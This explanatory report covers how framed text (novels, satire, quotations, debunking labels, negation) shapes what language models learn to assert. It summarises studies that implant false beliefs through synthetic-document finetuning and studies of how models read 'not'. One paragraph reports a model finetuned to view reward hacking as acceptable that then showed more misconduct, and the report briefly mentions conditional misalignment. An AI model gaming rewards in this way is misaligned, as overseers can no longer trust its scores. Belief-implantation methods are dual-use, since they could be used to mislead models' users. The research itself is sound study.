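# How fiction, satire, quotation and debunking text shape what language models assert

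## Stating a claim without asserting it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text. Much of it contains false statements that the writers never meant anyone to believe. Novelists invent events, satirists report things that did not happen, journalists quote people who are wrong, and fact-checkers repeat rumours in order to reject them. Human readers usually distinguish such a statement from the writer's attitude to it. Whether models trained on such text also do this is an empirical question, and much of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

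### One claim in six versions

Noah Lyles won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) uses the false claim that the English singer Ed Sheeran won it as the lead example for a set of training experiments. The claim is a convenient example because every model tested rejected it before training. A writer can present it in at least six ways.

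| Version | Example | Where the frame sits |
|---|---|---|
| News report | Ed Sheeran won the men's 100 metres in Paris on Sunday. | Nowhere: the writer vouches for the claim |
| Novel | Sheeran dipped at the line. When he looked up, the board had his name first. | On the cover or title page, perhaps 200 pages away |
| Satire | Ed Sheeran won the men's 100 metres on Sunday despite stopping halfway to tune his guitar. | In the identity of the publication, with a hint from the absurd detail |
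| Quotation | "Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres," a man outside the stadium told reporters. | Inside the sentence, which gives the words to somebody else |
| Hypothetical | If Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres, his autumn tour would have sold out twice over. | Inside the sentence, in the "if" and the verb forms |
| Debunking article | Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres, according to a post with two million views. The post is a hoax. | Mostly in the neighbouring sentence |

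The content of a passage is the claim it states, whether or not the author endorses it. All six versions have the same content. An author endorses a claim by offering it as true, and is mistaken or lying if it is false. Only the news writer endorses the claim here. The frame is whatever lets a reader work out how to take the content, such as a denial, a fiction label, quotation marks, the name of a satirical magazine or an "if".

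A model that repeats the novel as fact makes an error of its own, because the novelist never claimed that Sheeran won anything. If it repeated the false news report, it would be copying the error of the report's author. Content inside a frame can also be true. The novelist may well have the right city and year, and the man outside the stadium could be right about the next race. A reader who rejected everything in a frame would lose a lot of true information.

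Frames also differ in how easily they separate from their content. Copying the hypothetical sentence without its "if" breaks the grammar. A single page of the novel, posted on a forum, no longer has its title page. The satirical article loses its frame most easily, because most of the frame disappears when someone pastes the same words onto another site.

This report distinguishes two forms of debunking. A label marks a claim as false in separate sentences, such as a notice above a document warning that the story below is false. A local negation denies the claim within the sentence that states it, as in "Sheeran did not win". Mayne and colleagues trained models on both forms. They made the labeled documents by adding several sentences of warning at the top and bottom of documents that presented the claim as true. In a stronger version, they also put a reminder before and after every sentence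 that mentioned the claim. For the local negations, they generated new documents that described the claim as a myth. A careful person would learn from either set that the claim was false, but the models mostly came to assert the claims when trained on labeled documents and mostly learned the denials when trained on local negations.

### How a model learns from text

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For SmolLM3, a small open model, the vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next one. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of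 numbers that determine its output, so that this token becomes a little more probable. The quantity that training drives down, the loss, is the sum over all positions *t* of

−log p(token *t* | tokens 1 to *t* − 1).

If the next token in the text is "Sheeran", it adds about 4.6 to the loss when the model gave it a probability of 0.01 and about 0.1 when the model gave it 0.9. The loss formula has no term for truth or endorsement, so a model learns about them only to the extent that this helps it predict words.

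Developers train language models in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in text from the web, books, code and other sources. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective mixture. Post-training turns the resulting base model, which continues any text it is given, into an assistant that answers questions. It includes supervised training on example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring ones. For Olmo 3, an open family of models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of mid-training and 45 billion of post-training, which is less than 1% of the pretraining total. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, describes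 100 billion tokens of mid-training with a large share of mathematics and code; the rest of the 150 billion includes specialised training on long texts.

Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts. Developers use it in post-training, and researchers use it as an affordable way to find out what a model picks up from a given kind of document. In synthetic document finetuning, a common technique, researchers have a language model write thousands of varied documents (news stories, textbook passages, academic papers) that all treat a chosen claim as true, and then train a model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) typically used 40,000 such documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens for a single claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Olmo 3's pretraining text is roughly 300,000 times as large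 as those 20 million tokens, but half of the documents in the finetuning set concern one claim, a far higher share than in any pretraining collection.

Much of this finetuning uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, in which researchers freeze each large weight matrix *W* and train two thin matrices *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. The rank is the narrow dimension of *B* and *A*. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, a rank-64 adapter has about one million numbers, 1.6% as many as the roughly 67 million in the matrix. Slocum and colleagues normally used rank 64. They found that even rank 1 could get a model to assert a false claim reliably, but it took ten passes over the documents instead of one.

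All of this concerns text a model trains on. A model can also receive text in context, meaning in its prompt, as when a user pastes in an article and asks about it. This doesn't change the model's weights. The whole article, including its frame, is available for every token of the answer, but none of it remains after the conversation ends. After training, the model no longer has access to the document, and only the document's effect on the weights remains. If a user asks a finetuned model who won the 100 metres, the model can't refer back to the warning at the top of the training document.

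A model can give different answers depending on whether it gets the same information from its prompt or from finetuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) gave pretrained models matched information in one of these two ways, then tested what the models could infer from it. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt, with some exceptions. Mayne and colleagues found a similar gap for frames. Models largely rejected a labelled claim when the document was in the prompt, but asserted it after finetuning on that document. So showing that a chatbot can recognise satire in its prompt is weak evidence about what it would learn from satire in training.

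### What it means for a model to believe a claim

Researchers in this area often say that models "believe" things, but philosophers dispute whether this is justified. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out the easy argument in favour, which is that models seem to know a lot about the world, and knowing something involves believing it. The harder question is whether a model has internal states that represent the world or predicts text reliably without them. To count as beliefs, such states would also have to be the kind for which truth is the standard of correctness. If a man believes he is head chef at a French restaurant and he isn't, his belief is defective for that reason alone.

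Experimenters mostly avoid this issue. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, count a model as believing a fact if it behaves as if it does. By this definition, the basic measurement is a belief rate, the share of test answers in which the model treats the claim as true. Mayne and colleagues, for example, ask the model 50 questions of four types for each claim.

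Even under this modest definition, researchers can count answers differently, which changes the belief rates they report. Slocum and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each answer fitted the false version of events or the true one, and excluded answers too vague to classify. Sutradhar and Roger, who wanted a model to treat a claim in its prompt as its own knowledge, counted an answer only if it acted on the claim and never cited the prompt as the source. Their original model often went along with the claim but nearly always attributed it to the prompt, so its belief rate on most of their tests was close to zero. Under Slocum and colleagues' looser criterion, those answers would have counted as belief. Belief rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

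Repeating a claim is weak evidence of believing it, however belief is defined, and Slocum and colleagues proposed three tests that go further. They ran the tests on a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.3, using 24 false claims that ranged from plausible recent events to "egregious" falsehoods. For each claim, they compared synthetic document finetuning with a persuasive system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and with a method that edits particular weights directly.

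The first test is generality, meaning whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. One claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Both the prompted and the finetuned models generally used the false claims in such tasks. Directly editing the weights worked badly on this test.

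The second test, robustness, measures resistance to challenge. The researchers told the model that its recent finetuning had contained something false and that it should reason from common sense. They also showed it a text containing the claim and asked what was wrong with the text, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the finetuned ones mostly maintained it, except when it was egregious. The same test helps distinguish belief from pretence. When the researchers instructed an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true, it scored well on direct questions but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

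The third test measures what happens inside the model, mainly with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while it processes a sentence), multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results to classify the sentence as, for example, true or false. Researchers fit the weights on statements they know to be true or false, then apply the probe to the claim they want to test. Slocum and colleagues fitted theirs on 200 true and false statements about the categories of real-world entities, such as whether a named airline is a company. The probe classified most of the false claims as true in the finetuned models. It did the same in the prompted models, which gave up the claims when questioned, and this is a good reason not to rely much on a probe alone.

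The researchers trained a stricter probe specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, and it detected all but the most plausible implanted claims. The model did not necessarily represent the detected claims as false, however. One component of the probe responded to "what if" scenarios, so the model may represent implanted claims a little like hypotheticals. Other components tracked how normal or cautious something sounded, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probe may partly have been detecting a writing style.

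The hardest case for the definition is one of the egregious claims, that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues finetuned a model on documents in which force is proportional to 1/r³ instead of 1/r², so that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of the likelihood of finding planets around other stars. Yet when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing the law, it could identify the law as false.

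It is unclear whether this model believes in inverse-cube gravity, because it passes the first test and fails part of the second. The failure is probably due partly to the question, since a request to find the error implies that there is one. But the same request usually left the more plausible claims in place, so the model must also have kept some of the correct physics. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) offers a more useful way to describe the case. It proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains, and use as criteria for whether an internal representation counts as a belief, and allows that coherence and uniformity come in degrees. If these criteria are applied to behaviour instead, the gravity model does well on use and badly on coherence.

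It seems best, then, to treat belief in the behavioural sense as a set of rates, one for each kind of question, and to be wary of their average. Suppose a test has 40 physics problems and 10 requests for criticism. Two models that have learned quite different things could both have a belief rate of 80%. One uses the false law in every problem and rejects it in every criticism, while the other asserts the law four times out of five whatever the question.

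A model may express a claim consistently across every kind of question and still not behave as if it believed it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) finetuned a model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a training task is scored, as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this view much more often on direct questions, in related tasks and when challenged. Next, they used reinforcement learning to teach it to reward hack. A system prompt with a similar message during that training had kept reward hacking from leading to wider misconduct, and a real belief might have been expected to do the same. Instead, the finetuned model scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their misconduct measure across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for reward-hacking models that had neither the documents nor the prompt. Documents that linked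 reward hacking to particular ethical stances, a link the model did not already have, did shape its later behaviour as intended. The problem may therefore lie with claims that have to displace something the model has already learned.

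## Why next-word prediction does not settle what is learned

Suppose a developer finetunes a model on thousands of documents reporting that Ed Sheeran won at the Olympics, each under a notice that the report is false, until the model predicts the documents well. The model may have learned that such reports appear under such notices, or it may have learned that Sheeran won. Both are plausible, and both are compatible with a low loss on the documents.

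### The conditional and unconditional hypotheses

According to the conditional hypothesis, the model learns that the claim appears under a certain frame and repeats it only there. The argument goes as follows:

1. The loss falls whenever the model uses earlier text, including a label, to predict the next token better.
2. A label does improve prediction, because documents with a "this is false" notice name Sheeran as the winner and other documents name Noah Lyles.
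3. Large models can represent this difference, and training finds it.
4. A user who asks who won the race doesn't put the notice in front of the question.
5. Therefore the model tells the user that Lyles won.

Models can learn behaviour that depends on context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes finetuned models that behave acceptably under ordinary test prompts but misbehave when the prompt resembles their harmful training data. Models also pick up some signals about where information comes from, and *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) cites evidence that they give more weight to sources that appear reliable. They mostly handle labels correctly in a prompt, so they can connect a notice with the text below it before finetuning starts.

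Premise 2 is the weakest. A label improves prediction only if the training text also covers the same subject without the label and gives a different answer there. If every finetuning document about the men's 100 metres has both the notice and Sheeran's name, the model can predict the name from the subject alone.

According to the unconditional hypothesis, the model learns the claim itself and the frame has little effect:

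1. Many passages in the documents (the race, the medal ceremony, the interviews afterwards) become easier to predict if the model treats Sheeran as the winner.
2. Nothing else in the training text makes it costly to treat him as the winner everywhere.
3. When two solutions predict the training text equally well, training tends to reach the simpler one, and a claim without a condition is simpler than the same claim with one.
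4. Therefore the model treats Sheeran as the winner everywhere, including in its answers to users.

This is roughly what happened when Mayne and colleagues trained models on labelled documents. Some evidence also suggests that models represent the content of a sentence separately from its frame. *Represented but misread* (2026) fitted a linear probe on simple true and false statements about cities and countries, then applied it to negated statements. In the base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe sorted the negated statements the wrong way round. Its d′, the distance between the true and false groups in standard deviations, was −1.28 and −1.43. The probe had apparently been tracking whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". If training on framed text mainly strengthens a representation like this one, the frame would be lost. But other probes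 recovered the correct answers from the same models almost perfectly, so the models had represented the negation too. The study also did not test what models learn from framed documents.

Premise 3 is the most open to doubt. The model had already learned about Lyles before finetuning. To assert the false claim everywhere, it has to override what it learned, which isn't obviously a simpler change than adding an exception for documents with a notice on top.

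### Two models with the same loss

A small calculation with two models shows when the loss can distinguish between the two hypotheses. Each model makes only one prediction per document, the name of the winner. Model A gives the false name a probability of 0.9 after a "this is false" label and gives the true name 0.9 everywhere else. Model B ignores labels and always gives the false name 0.9 and the true name 0.1.

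Both models have a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats on a labelled document (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Over 100 labelled documents, each model's loss totals 10.5 nats, so training on these documents cannot favour either model, even though they would give opposite answers to a user who asked about the race. The training data could also include 10 unlabelled documents that give the true name.

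| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 labelled documents with the false name | 100 × 0.105 = 10.5 | 100 × 0.105 = 10.5 |
| 10 unlabelled documents with the true name | 10 × 0.105 = 1.1 | 10 × 2.303 = 23.0 |
| Total loss in nats | 11.6 | 33.6 |

Model B can't do much better by hedging. A model that ignores the label must give the same probabilities in both kinds of document. Its loss is lowest, at 33.5 nats, when those probabilities match the overall frequencies, 10/11 for the false name and 1/11 for the true one. Reducing the loss by the other 22 nats requires using the label.

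The labels are identical in both halves of the example. The other text on the subject penalises the unconditional solution, and the label only makes a better solution available. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) has a theorem with a similar condition. Relations of meaning can be recovered from the probabilities of texts as long as, for any two candidate meanings, some text has a different probability under each. The ten unlabelled documents are text of this kind. However, the theorem applies to an ideal model that knows the exact probabilities, and it gives no method for recovering the meaning.

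The amount of this other text varies a lot. Pretraining collections contain many reports of who won an Olympic final, and many pages that treat Harry Potter as a character in a book. A finetuning set may contain nothing else about the race, because the ordinary web pages that researchers mix in are unlikely to mention it. One claim that Penman tests is about an invented dentist in Portland. No collection contains any other text about him, so a model has only the frame as evidence.

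Even when the other text exists, its effect on the overall loss can be tiny. If each of the 110 documents in the example were 500 tokens long, the 22-nat difference between the two models would come to 0.0004 nats per token, too little to notice in the average loss. Training can still correct Model B, because the adjustment at each position depends on the error at that position, and B is badly wrong about the winner's name in the unlabelled documents.

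### Inductive bias

When the loss doesn't favour either solution, which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning procedure favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. This bias can come from the network's architecture or from the algorithm that adjusts the weights. In finetuning, it also comes from the weights the model starts with.

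Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrate this with a very simple language. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models, on strings such as *aabb* that follow two rules: the numbers of *a*s and *b*s match, and an *a* never follows a *b*. They then gave the model prompts that break the second rule, such as *abaa*, and checked whether it would still finish the string with matching numbers. No such prompt can occur in the training text, so the way a model continues it doesn't affect the training loss. The transformer followed the matching rule 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. The researchers trained two more models with an extra term in the loss, using helpful examples for one and misleading examples for the other. Both reached the same minimal test loss, but they followed the matching rule at very different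 rates.

If the finetuning set discusses the 100 metres only under labels, an unlabelled question about the race is in much the same position as *abaa*. The comparison isn't exact, because the finetuned model can also draw on its pretraining. A weaker form of the result holds for prompts that are merely rare. Reizinger and colleagues prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to the best possible loss and still be unable to learn from examples in its prompt, even when the best model can.

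The same thing happens outside toy languages. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) finds that models with equal pretraining loss perform differently on later tasks. Larger models did better than smaller ones at the same loss. Models also tended to improve on these tasks with more training after the pretraining loss had stopped falling, so the training algorithm must have been favoring some solutions over others with the same pretraining loss.

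The usual view is that training favours simple solutions. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias. The network can represent very complicated solutions, but training tends to find simpler ones that fit the data. If so, and if "Sheeran won" is simpler than "Sheeran won, in documents with a notice on top", the unconditional solution has an advantage.

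Networks may not always favour the simpler solution. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues for a bias towards simplicity, but describes it as one of many biases that networks are likely to have. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) gives a counterexample from image recognition. Researchers combined small photographs with an artificial signal that was enough to tell the two classes apart. A network strictly biased towards simplicity would have used the signal alone. When the signal lay in certain directions, some networks used the photographs and ignored the signal, although classifying the photographs was less accurate and probably much more complicated. What a network learns easily therefore depends on details of the network, and a person's sense of which solution is simpler is only a rough guide.

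The most direct evidence on labelled documents favours the unconditional solution. Mayne and colleagues trained a model to deny a claim while fitting the labelled documents just as well, but it drifted back to asserting the claim once they stopped training it on denials. This shows a bias in that setting but doesn't explain where it comes from.

### Label tokens and document tokens

The label that frames a document may be easy to neglect because it takes up few tokens compared with the whole document. Penman raises this only as a question in brackets, so it is a conjecture.

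The reasoning behind it would be that every token of a document affects the weights. One warning that Penman quotes is about 65 words long. If a warning of roughly 75 tokens were added at each end of a 500-token document, the warnings would make up 150 of the 650 tokens, or 23%. The warnings also resemble each other across documents, so the model soon predicts them well and they add little to the loss. The other 500 tokens are full of new details about training camps and medal ceremonies.

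Token counts can't be the whole explanation, however. Mayne and colleagues put reminders around every mention of the claim, which added many label tokens but made little difference. Local negation mostly worked, even though it can be as short as the word "not".

The conjecture would fit these results better if it counted the tokens that the claim helps to predict. In a labelled document, all the text between the warnings describes a world in which Sheeran won, however many warnings are added. The label may not help much in predicting that text, because the document makes the winner clear within a sentence or two. In a document that treats the victory as a myth, a model that relied on the myth would predict poorly throughout, for example by giving high probability to a medal ceremony where the text describes how the rumour began. This version is also speculative, but it could be tested by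 keeping the warnings fixed and varying how much of the document depends on the claim.

### How often people mention a claim

The calculation with Models A and B assumed that the unlabelled documents give the true name. In real collections, the other text depends on what people choose to write about, which is a poor guide to what is common and to what people believe.

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call this mismatch between the world and its description in text reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. They also report results from Knext, a program that uses hand-written rules to extract general claims from sentences. From a large body of text, it extracted the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times and the claim that the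 Sun may revolve around the Earth 126 times. Very few of the writers can have believed the second claim. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that such extractions may come from inaccurate or fantastical texts, or from denials that the program parsed incorrectly. A predictor that matched these counts would produce the second claim, rather than the first, 28% of the time.

Language models condition on far more than Knext did, but frequency still affects them. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59% of the probability it assigned to the correct and possible wrong solutions. When the errors all followed one false rule, the correct solution's share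 was 49%, about what copying the frequencies would give. When solutions by the false rule outnumbered correct ones by three to two, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at four to one in 90%. Krestnikov got a similar result with Wikipedia paragraphs in which one place name consistently replaced another, such as "Japan" for "France".

These models are small (the largest has about 3 billion weights), so it is unclear how far the result extends to large models. Correct solutions also kept an advantage over one consistent but incorrect rule that was constructed differently. Still, the result suggests that next-word prediction is least likely to filter out falsehoods like those in synthetic documents, because the documents all agree with each other.

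Large models do not always follow the raw frequencies in their training text. People rarely mention the usual colour of a familiar object, and earlier studies had found that small models exaggerated this bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome certain kinds of reporting bias. Similarly, a model could in principle avoid asserting a false claim that appears in a thousand debunking articles and nowhere else, if it learns that such articles repeat claims in order to refute them.

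Gordon and Van Durme explain reporting bias partly by a principle of the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers say as much as is informative and leave out what the listener already knows. Real writers follow this principle only loosely. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, started from a theory in which speakers never repeat themselves. Such a speaker would not say "I have two cats. I have a cat", so a low probability for the second sentence would be a sign that it follows from the first. The probabilities that language models assign did carry information about which sentences follow from which, but mostly in the opposite direction, with sentences that followed from earlier ones being more likely. In several text collections, the researchers found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them. They estimated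 that a speaker who avoided all redundancy would produce such sentences at most about 0.005% of the time. The models had evidently learned from the habits of real writers, who often summarise and explain. How a model interprets a denial may likewise depend on when people write denials.

### What a denial implies

People seldom deny something that nobody has suggested. A reader who had never seen a tree could work out from Gordon and Van Durme's example, "The tree had no branches", that trees usually have them. Denying a rumour likewise suggests that someone believed it, as in the title of Wagner-Egger and Gygax's (2018) paper on newspaper headlines, *Diana Was Not Involved in the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks!*

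In an experiment from *Semantics and pragmatics of social influence* (Gruenfeld and Wyer, 1992), participants read affirmations or denials that supposedly came from newspapers or reference works. Reading a denial of a claim they already assumed was false made participants believe the claim more. When the denial came from a newspaper, belief increased nearly as much as when the newspaper affirmed the claim. A likely reason is that newspapers print denials in response to something. The effect of denials disappeared when the researchers explicitly asked participants to consider the implications of what they had read.

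A reader who reasons well may also become slightly more confident in a claim after seeing it denied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people are saying Sheeran won the 100 metres, and that 1 in 1,000 stories of this kind is true. The claim then starts with a probability of one in a million, assuming that people would talk about it if it were true. Suppose also that a newspaper prints a denial with probability 0.5 if the story is going around, whether or not it is true, and with probability 0.00001 if it isn't. The probability that the story is going around, given a denial, is

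(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.98.

The probability that Sheeran won rises a thousandfold, to about 1 in 1,000, so the reader is still almost certain that he didn't.

A model trained on thousands of documents that deny a claim, when no other text mentions it, could correctly learn that people are making the claim. That would not justify asserting it. But "The following story is false: Sheeran won" and "Sheeran did not win" both suggest that somebody has been saying he won, so what denials imply is unlikely to be the main reason why labels and local negations affected the models so differently.

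## How models read the word "not"

A model that took "Sheeran did not win" to mean that he won could easily learn that claim from a denial. Researchers have tested how models read negation since 2019. Current models still make mistakes with it, but these have a more specific cause than the early results suggested, and they don't closely match what goes wrong in training.

### Early tests on masked models

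Most of the early work was on masked language models. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. These models learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas the models behind chatbots learn to predict the next token.

Ettinger's *What BERT is not* (2019) used sentence pairs from a 1983 study of human readers, such as "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a", with "bird" and "tree" as possible endings. A model that accounts for the "not" should rate "tree" as the more likely ending of the second sentence. *Life after BERT* (2022) tested more models and reported zero accuracy for BERT on simple negated sentences. RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, changed its prediction in a third of cases. A version of ALBERT, another relative, scored 28%, but mainly because of unrelated errors, such as completing both "An ant is a" and "An ant is not a" with "vegetable".

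People don't do well on this kind of measure either. The 1983 study recorded the N400, a brain response to unexpected words, and found that it was smaller for "bird" than for an unrelated word, even after "A robin is not a". The participants presumably understood the sentence, so the word a reader expects next is an imperfect guide to what the reader has understood, and this applies to models too.

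Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test with 42,867 negated sentences. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave "fly" a slightly higher probability after "cannot". For most models and sources of questions, adding "not" hardly changed the ranking of possible words (the rank correlation was above 0.85). The top answer still changed often. BERT-large gave the same top answer to both versions between 0.3% and 54% of the time, depending on the source of the questions. It correctly completed "Lexus is not owned by" with "Ferrari".

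Kassner and Schütze also placed a single misleading word in front of a sentence. BERT-large completed "Talk? Birds can" with "talk", even though the prompt only mentioned the word and asserted nothing about birds talking. With well-chosen words, this often made the model miss more than 60% of the answers it had previously got right. The effect remained when they put 20 neutral sentences, such as "Good to know", between the misleading word and the sentence to be completed.

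In their last experiment, the one most relevant to training, they trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial language with 200 subjects and 10 pairs of opposite adjectives. Half of the sentences were negative. For some subjects the model saw only one kind of sentence, such as "x is good", and had to infer the other kind, "x is not bad". It reproduced about 90% of the positive and negative sentences it had seen, but got only about 20% of the unseen ones right. It had memorised denials without learning what followed from them. When the researchers finetuned it to classify sentences as true or false, it classified every unseen sentence correctly.

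*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) found that next-token models of the GPT-3 generation, like masked models, were insensitive to negation in many tests. According to a summary of that work in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), larger models did no better or did worse, and only instruction finetuning helped.

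### Sensitivity and accuracy

Early tests tended to conflate whether "not" changes a model's predictions with whether it changes them enough. Newer studies separate the two. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote 162 questions in four formats each, making 648 pairs of prompts. A pair might consist of "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" (answer "frog") and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" (answer "dog"). They tested six base models with about 7 billion weights each.

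On the positive prompts, the models gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one 92% to 97% of the time. On the negated prompts, they did so only 45% to 58% of the time, which is close to guessing. But sensitivity, the share of pairs in which adding "not" shifts the odds towards the correct answer for the negated prompt, was 95% or higher for every model.

In a hypothetical example, a model might make "frog" 50 times as probable as "dog" after the positive prompt and twice as probable after the negated one. The "not" has reduced the odds by a factor of 25, so the model counts as sensitive to negation, but it still answers "frog". An accuracy score alone would suggest that the word had no effect.

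### One prompt, step by step

Zhou and colleagues traced such prompts through two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A transformer processes text in layers, and at each layer it has activations for every position. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. The other main component of a layer, the MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. The model predicts the next word from the activations at the last position.

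The layer numbers below are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They come from the whole set of prompts, not just the amphibian example.

1. In the first few layers, attention heads copy information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". By layer 4, a simple classifier can tell almost perfectly from the activations at that position whether the prompt contained a negation.
2. Around layer 14, attention heads bring a representation of the whole phrase "not an amphibian" to the last position. This representation raises the probability of words that fit the phrase, such as "mammal". Zhou and colleagues call this construction.
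3. The same heads lower the probability of words related to "amphibian". This is suppression, and it is the weaker effect.
4. Between about layers 17 and 25, MLPs turn the constructed representation into specific answers, such as "dog".
5. Other attention heads, most noticeably around layer 17, raise the probability of words that often occur with "amphibian", such as "frog", whether or not the prompt has a "not" in it. Zhou and colleagues call these heads shortcuts. If their effect is larger than that of the earlier steps, the model answers "frog".

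The evidence for construction and suppression comes from translating activations in the middle of the network directly into words. For "not a gas" the attention output favoured "solid", and for "not in Asia" it favoured "America". A second language model checked the ten most favoured words at each layer, and for more than 80% of prompts it found at least one that fitted the negated phrase. For more than 30%, it found words related to the original concept among the most suppressed ones. These counts are probably a little generous, since the annotator could accept matches as loose as "remaining" for "not biodegradable".

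The evidence for the shortcuts is stronger because it comes from disabling parts of the model. The researchers stopped attention heads from bringing in information from the rest of the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when they did this around layer 14 and rose around layer 17. Disabling all attention from a certain layer onwards raised Llama's accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8% and Mistral's from 45.2% to 65.9%, which still left about a third of the answers wrong. These gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the layer for each model by checking which one gave the best results.

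The shortcuts seem to form early in pretraining. In versions of OLMo 2 saved during pretraining, accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply at first, then recovered and levelled off. The model was sensitive to negation from an early stage.

### When the original answer comes back

Finetuned assistants also have this problem. Zhou and colleagues tested only base models from 2025 or earlier, but *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight finetuned assistants, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary version of a question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

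People rarely have reason to ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model that answers "Madrid" may be treating the "not" as a typo, as a helpful person might. The questions were checked for grammar and ambiguity, but this doesn't rule out a guess about what the user meant. However, the internal evidence points to a weak correction in many of the same cases. Without that evidence, I would read these percentages as an upper limit on failures of comprehension.

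The evidence from inside models comes mainly from Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. When asked for the capital of Spain, certain attention heads look up the answer by attending to "Spain", and they attend to it less when the question is negated. In one such head, the share of attention on the words that identify the answer fell from 36% to 9% when the model went on to change its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the original. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. A set of neurons in the MLPs then promotes a particular city, such as Paris.

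These neurons favour much the same candidates whatever the original answer was. If they favour Paris, the model can answer Paris instead of Madrid when asked which city is not the capital of Spain, but Paris is the wrong answer when the question is about France. Gemma changed its answer in 53% of cases when its usual reply to negated questions differed from the original answer, and in 34% when the two were the same. Models also repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, although knowing the answer should make it easier to exclude.

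This account gives construction a smaller role than Zhou and colleagues do. The difference may come from the questions, since "not a gas" has a natural opposite for the model to construct and "not Madrid" doesn't. The two studies also used different models, so this explanation is a guess. Both found that the network registers the negation and that stronger support for the original answer can override it. Training can reduce this weakness. Yoon and colleagues finetuned Gemma on one set of factual questions to make larger corrections when it was more confident, and the rate of changed answers on five other sets rose from 47% to 85%.

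### Judging negated statements

*Represented but misread* used a more direct test of whether models understand a denial than asking for an alternative to Madrid. It used 748 pairs of statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true, and "The city of Bokaro is not in India", which is false. Models had to answer "True" or "False".

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time. A model that does this is right about half of the statements, so accuracy would reveal little. The study instead took the probability of "True" relative to "False" for each statement and calculated d′, which measures how well these scores separate true statements from false ones. The formula is

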